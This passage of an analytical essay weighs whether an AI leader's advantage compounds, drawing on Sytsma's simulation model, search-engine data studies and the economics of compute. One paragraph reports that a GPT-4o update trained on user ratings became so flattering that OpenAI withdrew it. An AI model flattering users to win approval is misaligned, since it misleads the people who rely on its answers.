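| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

The evidence behind these ranges varies. The lower end of λx comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value, which usually assume 15% a year. The upper end comes from a rough estimate of what automated AI research could add. Sytsma based λz on the spread of smartphones and λh on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. There are no data for β and ρ, which turn out to matter a great deal, so Sytsma chose a range wide enough to include both no effect and a very strong one.

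### When the lead grows

The head starts last two years at most and then fade, so the long-run outcome depends on the other terms. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that X and Z settle into growing at the same rate, g. The first two equations become

g·X = λx·X + β·Z

g·Z = ρ·X + λz·Z

Eliminating X and Z gives

(g − λx)(g − λz) = β·ρ

The larger solution for g is the long-run growth rate of the lead, so it plays the same role as λ in dG/dt = λG. If λx and λz are both negative, g is positive exactly when

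β·ρ > λx·λz

The left side measures the strength of the deployment flywheel, in which better technology leads to wider use, which in turn improves the technology. The right side measures how quickly the two gaps would close without the flywheel.

For example, suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, which makes the right side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01, g is −0.1, and the lead halves about every seven years. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09, g is +0.1, and the lead doubles about every seven years. A change between two values that don't look extreme within a range of 0 to 1 can therefore turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

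A lead can also grow because better AI helps the leader improve its technology further. If λx is positive, g is at least λx, so the lead grows even if β and ρ are zero. But λx is positive only if the help that better AI gives to the leader's research outweighs the follower's copying and other catching up, so AI that speeds up research is not enough by itself to make a lead compound.

When hardware is the limit, better technology can no longer widen the use of AI directly. The leader first has to earn more and spend some of the income on hardware. With quick investment, the growth rate then comes from

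(g − λx)(g − λh − μ) = β·μ

If λx and λh + μ are both negative, the lead grows when

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

In the example of the growing lead, β is 0.3. If hardware now runs short, so that λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03. The lead then shrinks at 0.05 a year instead of growing at 0.1, and would grow again only if β were above 0.6. If μ were 0.1, a β above 0.2 would be enough, because higher income would then bring in hardware much faster.

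Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, which gives the follower more time. But it changes neither condition, so it doesn't turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

### Why most of the simulated leads grew

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing every parameter at random from its range and simulating 20 years. The runs are split equally among four head-start lengths, each with quick and slow investment. The table shows how often the lead was of the shrinking kind and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

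| Head start | Lead shrinks (quick / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap (quick / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start produced more hundredfold gaps but had almost no effect on how often the lead shrank. This follows from the conditions above, which do not contain φ, ξ or ψ. In this model, a big lead does not necessarily compound and can be temporary.

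A compounding lead can also stay small. A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In runs where the lead was growing but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income ended at an average of only 1.3 times the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Of the other 82, hardware reinvestment drove 80 and the deployment flywheel drove 2. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach that gap of about 10 years when λx was positive and 14.5 years when it was not.

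The first of these counts depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of random draws are positive, and a positive λx always makes the lead grow. The finding that only about a fifth of leads shrink is therefore mostly a result of this choice, not evidence that shrinking leads are unlikely.

About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap (1,942 of roughly 2,500), compared with only about 5% of the others (82 of roughly 1,500). If a positive λx had just a 10% chance, about 13% of the reweighted runs would reach a hundredfold gap, and the lead would shrink in about half. Self-feeding technology would still account for most of the hundredfold gaps.

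### Why deployment alone rarely produced a huge lead

Sytsma attributes the rarity of the deployment flywheel partly to the "knife-edge nature of the required conditions" and partly to hardware shortages. The parameter ranges support only the hardware explanation. When λx is negative, about 86% of random draws from these ranges satisfy β·ρ > λx·λz. If hardware were always plentiful, the lead would shrink in only about 5% of all runs.

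Applying the hardware condition instead to the same ranges gives a shrinking lead in about 20% of runs, close to the 20% to 24% in the simulations. Deployment therefore seems to have outgrown hardware in nearly every run. With λx at −0.15 and every other parameter in the middle of its range, the lead would grow at 0.31 a year if hardware were plentiful, but shrink at about 0.005 a year in a hardware shortage.

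So the two cases are weak evidence against flywheels based on use, because they mostly reflect an assumption, possibly too strong, that hardware responds slowly to income. Sytsma set μ between 0.003 and 0.1 to represent spending 0.3% to 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure. But μ measures an effect on the growth rate of hardware, which also depends on how much hardware a bloc already has.

Suppose two blocs each own hardware worth 10 and spend 3% of their income on more each year. One has an income of 100, so it spends 3 and adds 30% to its hardware. The other has an income of 200, so it spends 6 and adds 60%. The log income gap of 0.69 raises the growth rate by 0.30, which implies a μ of about 0.4, four times the top of Sytsma's range. As the richer bloc's stock grew, the same spending would add a smaller percentage to it, which would make λh more negative.

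In Sytsma's equation for ordinary capital, such as factories, these two effects are equal in size. If hardware behaved the same way, λh + μ would be zero and any positive β would make the lead grow. Hardware reinvestment could therefore make leads compound more often than the 80 cases suggest. Finding out would require better evidence on how quickly income turns into usable chips and power.

### What a follower could do about a growing lead

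Sytsma also tested two responses by the follower on the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap. Each response began when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The first, called full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of infrastructure. Its medium version lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02, cuts β and μ by a fifth, and raises τ by 40%. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other countries. Its medium version lowers λz by 0.02, cuts ρ by a fifth, and cuts β by a tenth. For both responses, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

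| Response | Technology feeds on itself | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

The percentages are the share of hundredfold gaps that the response prevented within 20 years. Denial worked well against hardware reinvestment because it weakened several links in the loop at once, though there were only about 80 such runs to test. It did little when technology growth was self-reinforcing, but the size of the policy almost guaranteed this. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values of λx go up to 0.5, so it could turn λx negative in at most about 12% of the positive draws. The result shows that a small reduction in self-reinforcement doesn't stop it. A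 policy that prevented most of the leader's research gains, or shared them, might do much better.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. The table only partly supports this, since strengthening denial without starting it earlier raised its success rate from 30% to 93% when technology did not feed on itself. Timing also has a limited role in the equations. Once the head starts have faded, doubling all the gaps doubles the speed at which they change, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. A policy strong enough to reverse a twofold lead would therefore eventually reverse a tenfold one. Acting early keeps the lead smaller and leaves more time before it reaches a hundredfold, but the model has no point of no return. There might be one in reality, because a much poorer follower could become unable to carry out the policy.

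### If the parameters change

Sytsma keeps every parameter constant for 20 years, which is a strong assumption for a technology that changes this quickly. In the earlier example, the lead grows at 0.1 a year, with β and ρ at 0.3. If the leader learned less from each additional year of use, so that β halved every five years, the loop would fall below the threshold after about six years. If AI systems became better at learning from use, β could rise instead, and a shrinking lead could begin to grow. Evidence that a flywheel worked in the past is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will keep working.

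Catching up may also become easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that this could stop a lead from growing forever and leave it very large but finite. The final lead could also be smaller, depending on how quickly catching up gets easier. Suppose a lead G, measured in natural log units, would grow by 0.1 a year, but each unit of G lowers that rate by 0.05. Growth then stops at G = 2, when the leader is 7.4 times as far along. If each unit lowers the rate by only 0.02, growth stops at G = 5, when the leader is about 150 times as far along.

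Research on countries also allows for the opposite pattern. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) compares two ways technology might spread. If R is the leader's productivity divided by the follower's and c is a constant, diffusion adds c(R − 1) to the follower's growth rate in the exponential version and c(1 − 1/R) in the logistic version. With c at 5% a year, a follower at half the leader's level gains 5 percentage points in the exponential version and 2.5 in the logistic one. At a tenth of the leader's level, it gains 45 points in the exponential version and 4.5 in the logistic one.

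The logistic gain can never exceed c, so a leader would pull away permanently if its growth from its own efforts exceeded the follower's by more than 5 points. A country can fall behind in this way if it has too few skilled people to use the technology it could copy. An AI developer with very little compute might be in a similar position, since it could know how a rival trained a model and still be unable to train one.

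For companies, the evidence so far points to quick catching up. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) use ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, to measure how far each developer trailed the leader in categories such as coding and mathematics before releasing a new model. For every additional 10 points a developer had trailed by, its new model improved by 4.8 points more. The relationship was strongest among the weaker models, which hints that catch-up strengthens as the gap widens.

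Raman and colleagues also found that the leading model's margin over the tenth-ranked one fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. This is equivalent to a λ of about −0.35 a year, slightly faster than the quickest diffusion Sytsma considered. This net figure already includes the effect of any flywheels operating at the time. However, the tenth-ranked model is not usually the leader's closest rival, and people comparing short answers may miss differences that matter in long or difficult work.

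*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a much faster rate for rival countries, with diffusion closing 10.6% of the capability gap each month, or about −1.3 a year. Gan assumed this rate rather than measuring it, based on a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan's capability index also differs from Sytsma's technology measure, so the comparison is rough. But if λx were −1.3 and λz were −0.2, β and ρ would each have to be above about 0.5, instead of 0.2, for the lead to grow.

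Gan's model also shows how a lead can last without compounding. Let the leader advance by ν points a month and the follower's own research by a points, and let diffusion close a share δ of the gap. The gap then moves towards

G* = (ν − a) / δ

If the leader gains 5 points a month, the follower gains 1 by itself and δ is 0.106, the gap settles at about 38 points. A gap that starts smaller will grow for a while and then stop. If research automation raised the leader's speed to 9 points a month and left the follower's unchanged, the gap would grow again and settle at about 75. The gap could therefore grow for a few years because the leader has become faster, even if its lead is not self-reinforcing.

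### Three questions for any flywheel

The conditions suggest three questions about any input, such as user data, compute, synthetic data or AI research labour. Does a lead bring in more of the input? Does more of it still speed up progress? Can rivals get the input another way?

A lead can reinforce itself only if having a better model brings the developer more of an input than its rivals get. In Sytsma's model, ρ and μ measure this link. Since β multiplies them, a flywheel needs both this link and the one β measures. A company could learn a great deal from each user and still gain nothing from its lead if customers chose the cheaper model. Raman and colleagues found that use on OpenRouter became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number of developers, meaning the number of equally popular developers that would give the same concentration, rose by a factor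 of 2.7. Models near the top of the ratings still received most of the traffic, so quality mattered, but it did not give a single leader a growing share.

Extra input may also become less useful. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that, because of diminishing returns to compute, even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than others' will eventually have little advantage. Their later paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), explains that this conclusion depends on measuring capability with a score that has a maximum. The leader gets close to the maximum first, and the follower then closes the gap.

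Suppose a model's distance from a perfect score of 100 halves with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. Two developers start at 0, and the leader achieves a tenfold increase every year while the follower takes two years. After two years they score 75 and 50. After eight years they score 99.6 and about 94, so the gap has fallen from 25 points to 6. Meanwhile, the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from 10 times to 10,000 times, and the follower's lag from one year to four. Whether the lead has shrunk depends on whether the last few points matter, and they might matter a lot for a task such as finding a flaw in secure software.

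Having more of an input also doesn't widen a relative lead unless it raises the growth rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same exponential rate. Forethought argues that a larger economy could grow faster because of its size if AI let countries turn output directly into more labour, though it describes the argument as speculative.

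Rivals may be able to buy the input, copy what it produced or find a substitute. Forethought considers this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. If American AI systems taught workers in German factories to build advanced robots, for example, much of the new productive capacity would be in Germany. A country with a quarter of world output could also grow faster than any of its rivals would alone and still fall behind if they traded with one another and grew as a single economy. Sytsma's model has only two blocs, so it leaves out any third country that could supply the follower.

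## Whether user data keeps the leader ahead

A better model attracts more users, who leave records as they ask questions, rate answers, correct mistakes, and accept or reject the model's work. The developer can select the useful records and train its next model on them. If people notice the improvement, more of them will use the model, and the cycle repeats.

How much this matters depends on the gain of the loop, meaning the fraction of an advantage that comes back after one full turn. Suppose a 10-point lead brings in enough extra data to add 3 points, a gain of 0.3. Those 3 points bring in another 0.9, then 0.27, and the lead settles at 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 points. It keeps growing only if the gain is 1 or more. Sytsma's condition for the deployment flywheel, β·ρ > λx·λz, is the same test. When both λs are negative, it can be rewritten as

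(β / |λx|) · (ρ / |λz|) > 1

where the first bracket is the long-run effect of use on technology and the second is the long-run effect of technology on use. User data can therefore help a leader without making its lead compound.

### Learning from everyone and learning about one customer

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) separates two kinds of learning from user data. Google Maps uses every driver's movements to improve its traffic predictions for all drivers, while a Nest thermostat learns the preferences of one household. An AI developer does the first when it trains a model on many people's chats, and the second when its chatbot remembers one customer's projects. This memory makes the customer reluctant to leave, because a rival would have to start from nothing, but it doesn't improve the model for anyone else.

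In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price for the same customers in every period. A product's value is its standalone quality, s, plus f(N), the value of what the company has learned from N periods of sales. Let A be the average value of learning that a company would offer if it won every customer from now on:

A = (1 − δ) · [f(N) + δ·f(N + 1) + δ²·f(N + 2) + …]

Here δ, which is below 1, is the weight on each period relative to the one before. The entrant wins if its advantage in standalone quality is at least the incumbent's A minus the entrant's A.

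Suppose that learning is worth 0, 6, 9 and 10 to customers after zero, one, two and three periods, and never more than 10. The incumbent has finished learning, so its A is 10. The entrant has no data, but if δ is 0.9, its A is about 8.6. It can therefore win with a product that is only 1.4 better in other respects, even though its lack of data makes the product worth 10 less to customers today. It sells below cost while it learns and recovers the money later. If δ is 0.5, later profits matter less and the entrant has to be 6.1 better.

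The company that wins the first period wins all the later ones, so the loop entrenches one company. But that company may be the one that started with less data, especially if it can eventually learn more from the data it gets.

If both products had to be free, customers would compare only what the companies offer today, and the entrant would have to be better by the full 10. Many people use chatbots without paying, which helps an incumbent, but an entrant can still subsidise them with generous usage limits or by giving away a model that rivals charge for.

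The same company wins whether learning is across users or within them, but it earns less when learning is within users. Customers can foresee that they will be harder to win away later, so they demand a lower price at the start. When products learn in both ways, each customer wants to settle on the product that others will use, because it will improve the most. If everyone expects the incumbent to stay popular, it can win even when customers would be better off moving together to the entrant. In a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright argue that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as a telephone becoming more useful as more people have one.

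### When a market tips to one company

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more worrying conclusion. In their model, user data makes it cheaper to improve a product. A company that wants to raise its quality by x pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its share of customers in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovation and α is the importance of user data. If α is 0.5, the second term costs 0.1 per unit of improvement for a company with 80% of customers, and 0.4 for a company with 20%. The two companies take turns to invest, and customers move towards the better product.

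In the long run, one company takes the whole market from almost any starting point, although its rival may win back a few customers every other period. With α and γ both at 0.5, less than 2% of the possible starting gaps would leave both companies with customers throughout the next 20 periods. Both then invest very little. The smaller company gives up because it knows its rival could match any improvement more cheaply, so the larger one no longer has to try. Frontier AI does not look like this, since both leaders and challengers have kept investing.

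The result depends on quality having no maximum. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if there were one, the smaller company would catch up as the leader approached it. In the model, the benefit of data also depends on a company's share of customers, not on how many records it has. A company with 20% of a billion users is therefore at the same disadvantage as one with 20% of a thousand, although the first might have all the data it could use.

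Two simple learning curves show how much this matters. Suppose a leader collects 10 million useful records a month and a rival collects 2.5 million. On the first curve, quality is 100·N / (N + 10), where N is the number of records in millions, so it always stays below 100. On the second, each doubling of records adds 5 points, without limit.

| Month | Leader's quality, first curve | Rival's quality, first curve | Gap, first curve | Gap, second curve |
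|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 71.4 | 19.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 97.6 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 10 |

On the first curve, the rival nearly catches up despite always having a quarter of the leader's data. On the second, the performance gap stays constant, at the gain from two doublings of data. If the rival started a year late but then collected as many records a month as the leader, it would gradually catch up on both curves. On the second, it would be 5 points behind after the leader's second year and less than 1 point behind after the tenth. User data can therefore give the leader a lasting advantage if it keeps a larger share of users, but not if it only started earlier.

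That advantage compounds only if it brings in enough new users. Suppose a 10-point lead gives the leader 60% of users and the rival 40%. The leader then collects 1.5 times as much data as the rival. On the second curve, where each doubling of data adds 5 points, this is worth about 2.9 points. Dividing by the original 10-point lead gives a gain of 0.29. The lead compounds only if the gain exceeds 1, which would require each doubling to add more than 17 points.

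### What search engines have learned from clicks

The best measurements of how user data affects quality come from web search, where clicks are an easily collected sign that a page answered the query. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva et al., 2025) reports an experiment that the small German search engine Cliqz ran for the study in April 2020. Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries with the same algorithm and web index, but with 12 different amounts of user data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. People who did not know where the results came from then rated a sample of them, covering 493 of the queries, along with Google's and Bing's results.

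For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still improving when it used all of its data, and Cliqz was well behind both larger companies. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, although people typed each one only about once a week. Cliqz announced soon after the experiment that it was closing.

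The method may exaggerate the value of the last part of the data. To imitate a smaller dataset, Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen fraction and rounded down. So a link with a single click disappeared at every level below 100%, whereas a real search engine with half the data would have kept about half of such links. Klein and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. Retraining would probably have made the results worse.

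In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger follower, Microsoft's Bing. They took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year and tracked how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. To exclude changes in who was searching, they counted only improvements that came from changes in the top result. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by about half a percentage point, so the returns were close to the second curve in the table. With Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

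The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. If each doubling of data adds about the same amount, a follower's disadvantage depends on how many doublings behind it is. In the simulations by Allcott and colleagues, Bing has 11% of the American desktop market, so access to everyone's data would give it about nine times as much, or a little over three doublings. Cliqz was much smaller and had many more doublings to make up. The number of searches may also understate a large company's advantage. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) used data from Yahoo and found that knowing more about each user makes learning across users more efficient.

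Better results also have to attract users, and this half of the loop seems weaker. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with a final sample of 1,461 participants. They offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for half of those users a browser extension reversed the order of the results on each page. This half rated Bing lower, and their clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points. But Bing's later share of their searches fell by only 3.4 points, within the margin of error, though the true fall could have been as large as 9 points.

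Trying the product had a clearer effect. Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing when the researchers asked them to choose. Of those who accepted the $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third chose to stay with it afterward. Many people had underestimated Bing and had no occasion to learn otherwise because Google was their default.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated both halves of the loop together. Feedback from data increased the effects of other changes on market share by only about 1%, which implies a gain of roughly 0.01. Giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share at 88.9%, while removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality reduced it to about 76%. They call the data estimates more speculative than their other findings, but the effect stayed small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that the experiment allowed.

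### From clicks to chats and agents' work

A chat record is often harder to learn from than a click. Someone who stops asking questions may have found the answer or given up, and someone who rates an answer highly may just have enjoyed it. Having the most ratings is little help if they reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and partly blamed the new signal.

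Programming gives clearer feedback, because tests pass or fail and programmers keep or delete the code. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day on users' responses. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but is not evidence of a better general model.

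*The Task Frontier Race* (2026) includes this difference between tasks in its model of the loop. User records are most useful where people can see and correct mistakes, as in programming, and least useful where errors are hidden or disastrous, as in some medical work. In the model, a lead grows only if the extra data adds to it faster than rivals' ordinary catching up reduces it.

Suppose that catching up removes 10% of the gap each month and that a 10-point lead again gives the leader 60% of users and the rival 40%. Catching up then takes 1 point a month off the lead. For the lead to grow, the data from the leader's extra 20% of the market must add more than 1 point a month, which means that data from the whole market would have to add more than 5. If it added 6, a small lead would grow to about 40 points and stop there, with the leader serving 83% of users. A company cannot serve more than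 the whole market, so even when user data adds enough for a lead to grow, the leader eventually runs out of new users to gain.

In this model, the leader can also keep its users without learning anything valuable from them. A chatbot's memory of past conversations could have this effect. Keeping users this way would protect revenue, which might pay for better AI models, but that is a separate feedback loop.

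Developers also cannot train on everything their customers do. In 2025, Anthropic began training on chats and coding sessions from consumer users who allowed it, and extended storage of those records to five years. The change did not apply to business customers or to companies that build products on its models. OpenAI also trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and excludes business data by default. Business accounts cover much of the long, skilled work that an agent could learn the most from. A developer with many business customers may therefore have less usable data than one would expect from its sales.

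Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling how companies generate and obtain future data, not from owning large existing datasets. This may become a bigger concern as agents spread. A company that builds an agent into its own browser or office software can see which actions succeed. Rivals cannot easily buy those records, though the company still needs permission to train on them.

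### Whether the most popular developer has had the best model

OpenAI has had a very large consumer audience since it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has held first place for most of the time since GPT-4. This is weak evidence for the user-data loop, because OpenAI's longest lead came from GPT-4, whose main training run finished in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT's users could have helped only with the model's later refinement. OpenAI's other large jump, to reasoning models, came with a new training method.

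Companies with much smaller chatbot audiences have also caught up. Anthropic took first place twice in 2024, when far more people used ChatGPT than Claude. DeepSeek's app became popular worldwide only after its R1 model had cut China's lag to about a month. Google's search engine and other products already had billions of users, but OpenAI and Anthropic both led before Google did.

These cases show that other differences between companies have been large enough to outweigh any advantage from user data. The data may still have helped OpenAI, which might have lost first place more often without it.

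Being ahead brings a developer more user data, but the effect is weak. Better models attract users, but so do low prices, defaults and familiarity, and use on OpenRouter has spread across models from more developers. Whether more data still speeds up progress depends on the task. Returns probably diminish quickly for common questions and more slowly for rare questions and for long tasks with a clear result.

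Rivals can also get much of what they need by paying experts to write and grade examples, testing a model's work automatically, or training on a stronger model's answers. Klein and colleagues describe a similar case of borrowing in search, where a smaller Chinese search engine used the market leader's search suggestions to improve its own. When it lost access in an experiment, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. The leader's data had therefore been valuable, but the smaller engine had benefited from it without having the leader's users.

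User data alone therefore probably doesn't make a general-purpose AI developer's lead compound. The search estimate of 0.01 can't be used as the gain for AI, because it is too uncertain and search is too different from AI. But for the gain to reach 1, both halves of the loop would have to be much stronger than they were for Bing. Coding agents are the most likely exception, because their records are informative and a developer can retrain on them quickly.

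Nearly all of this evidence concerns rival companies. A country's developers could together learn more than any one company does, but only if they shared their user data, and competing companies have little reason to do so.

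## Whether revenue and compute keep the leader ahead

A better model can also earn its developer more money. The developer can spend that money on compute to run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. If its next model is better as a result, the developer earns more again.

We can judge how strong this loop would have to be by converting compute leads into months. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, and that better methods make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 14 a year. A developer with twice its rival's compute and the same methods would then be about three months ahead (ln 2 / ln 14 ≈ 0.26 years). With ten times as much, it would be about ten and a half months ahead.

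Suppose a new method puts a developer three months ahead, and the lead brings in enough revenue to buy 30% more compute than its rival has. The extra compute is worth about 1.2 months. Each month of lead therefore adds another 0.4 months, a loop gain of 0.4, and the lead settles at about five months. For the lead to compound, a three-month lead would have to bring in enough revenue to buy almost twice the rival's compute. If the leader's compute stays at a fixed multiple of the rival's, it gives only a fixed lead in months.

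### Why high fixed costs favour few companies

A developer pays much of the cost of a model before selling anything, and can then serve each customer fairly cheaply. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. That works out to $130 per customer for a company with a million customers, and $13 for one with ten million. The same model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the cost over many industries.

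These fixed costs have been rising quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. If costs rise faster than the market, the market can support fewer companies. Suppose customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each company $2 billion a year. Six companies can then share the market and break even. If the cost triples every year while the market doubles, the market can support two companies after two years and one after three. If the market quadruples every year, it can support ten after two years. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

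Price competition makes the fixed costs harder to recover. In late 2024, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which is what economists expect when products are nearly identical. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until a few survivors dominated the market. Some smaller AI developers had already given up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai.

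But the leader may not pull away even in a market with few companies. Three remaining companies with equal budgets could keep overtaking one another for years.

### How investors fund followers

The loop works best if developers pay for compute out of revenue, and so far they have not been able to. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that AI companies were not yet profitable, mainly because of their research costs. Investors cover the difference because they expect future profits, so a company with little revenue can still buy a lot of compute.

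xAI is the clearest example. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model had reached the top three on the LM Arena ratings. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

Large technology companies have also funded several competing developers. By late 2024, Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Alibaba and Tencent had invested in Moonshot, which later made Kimi K3. Alphabet was funding a rival of its own lab, Google DeepMind. Funding a rival can make sense for a company that sells cloud computing, because some of the money comes back when the developer rents its chips. OpenAI tried to limit such funding in October 2024 by asking investors in its $6.6 billion round not to back its rivals.

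Suppose a leader earns 20 and a follower earns 5. If both spend all their revenue on compute, the leader has four times as much, which gives it a lead of about six months. If investors then give each company 30, the totals are 50 and 35, and the lead falls to less than two months. But if investors expect the leader to win and split the same 60 as 55 and 5, the totals are 75 and 10, and the lead rises to about nine months. Outside capital therefore weakens the loop only as long as investors think followers have a chance. If investors lost confidence in the followers, the lost funding would be part of the reason they fell behind.

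### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In an essay, Epoch AI asks whether developers with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute can make up for the shortfall by using compute more efficiently. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Only inventing better methods could put them ahead, but the other two could bring them close enough to overtake the leaders later.

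A shortage of compute can encourage inventiveness. DeepSeek, for example, developed new techniques for designing and training its models. A risky idea also costs less to try on a small training run than on a much larger one.

Even so, Epoch AI expects the richer companies to innovate faster. Testing whether a method still works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs. One of these is the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Richer companies can also hire the best researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which is still about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. According to Korinek and Vipra, researchers also prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious work, so new companies have to pay extra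 to attract them.

Others have sometimes copied a leading AI system quickly. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that it used about half as much compute.

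Reasoning models spread even faster. Several companies released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI also mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Once one company has shown that a method works, others can put more effort into it with less risk of wasting money.

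Copying has limits. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. It would also need experiments to find out which details mattered, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Ideas and people also move to the leaders as well as away from them. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, but many others have left universities for the largest companies. The leaders can also read their rivals' papers and study their open-weight models.

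Leaders have also become more secretive. According to Korinek and Vipra, most AI developers shared their research quite freely before ChatGPT. When METR measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

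Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though distillation might narrow it severalfold. If all their efforts made followers four times as efficient as the leader, the remaining gap would be 2.5-fold, a lag of about four months, which is close to Kimi K3's 133 days. On private tests, however, open models lag by eight to ten months, nearly what a tenfold gap would produce if followers were no more efficient than the leader.

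### Whether scale or better methods matter more

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of each model's benchmark score came from training compute, from methods shared across the field, and from the developer's own methods. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

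Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. The top model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied, while shared improvements in methods were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They estimate that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. If the leader scores 80%, a rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would score about 64%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

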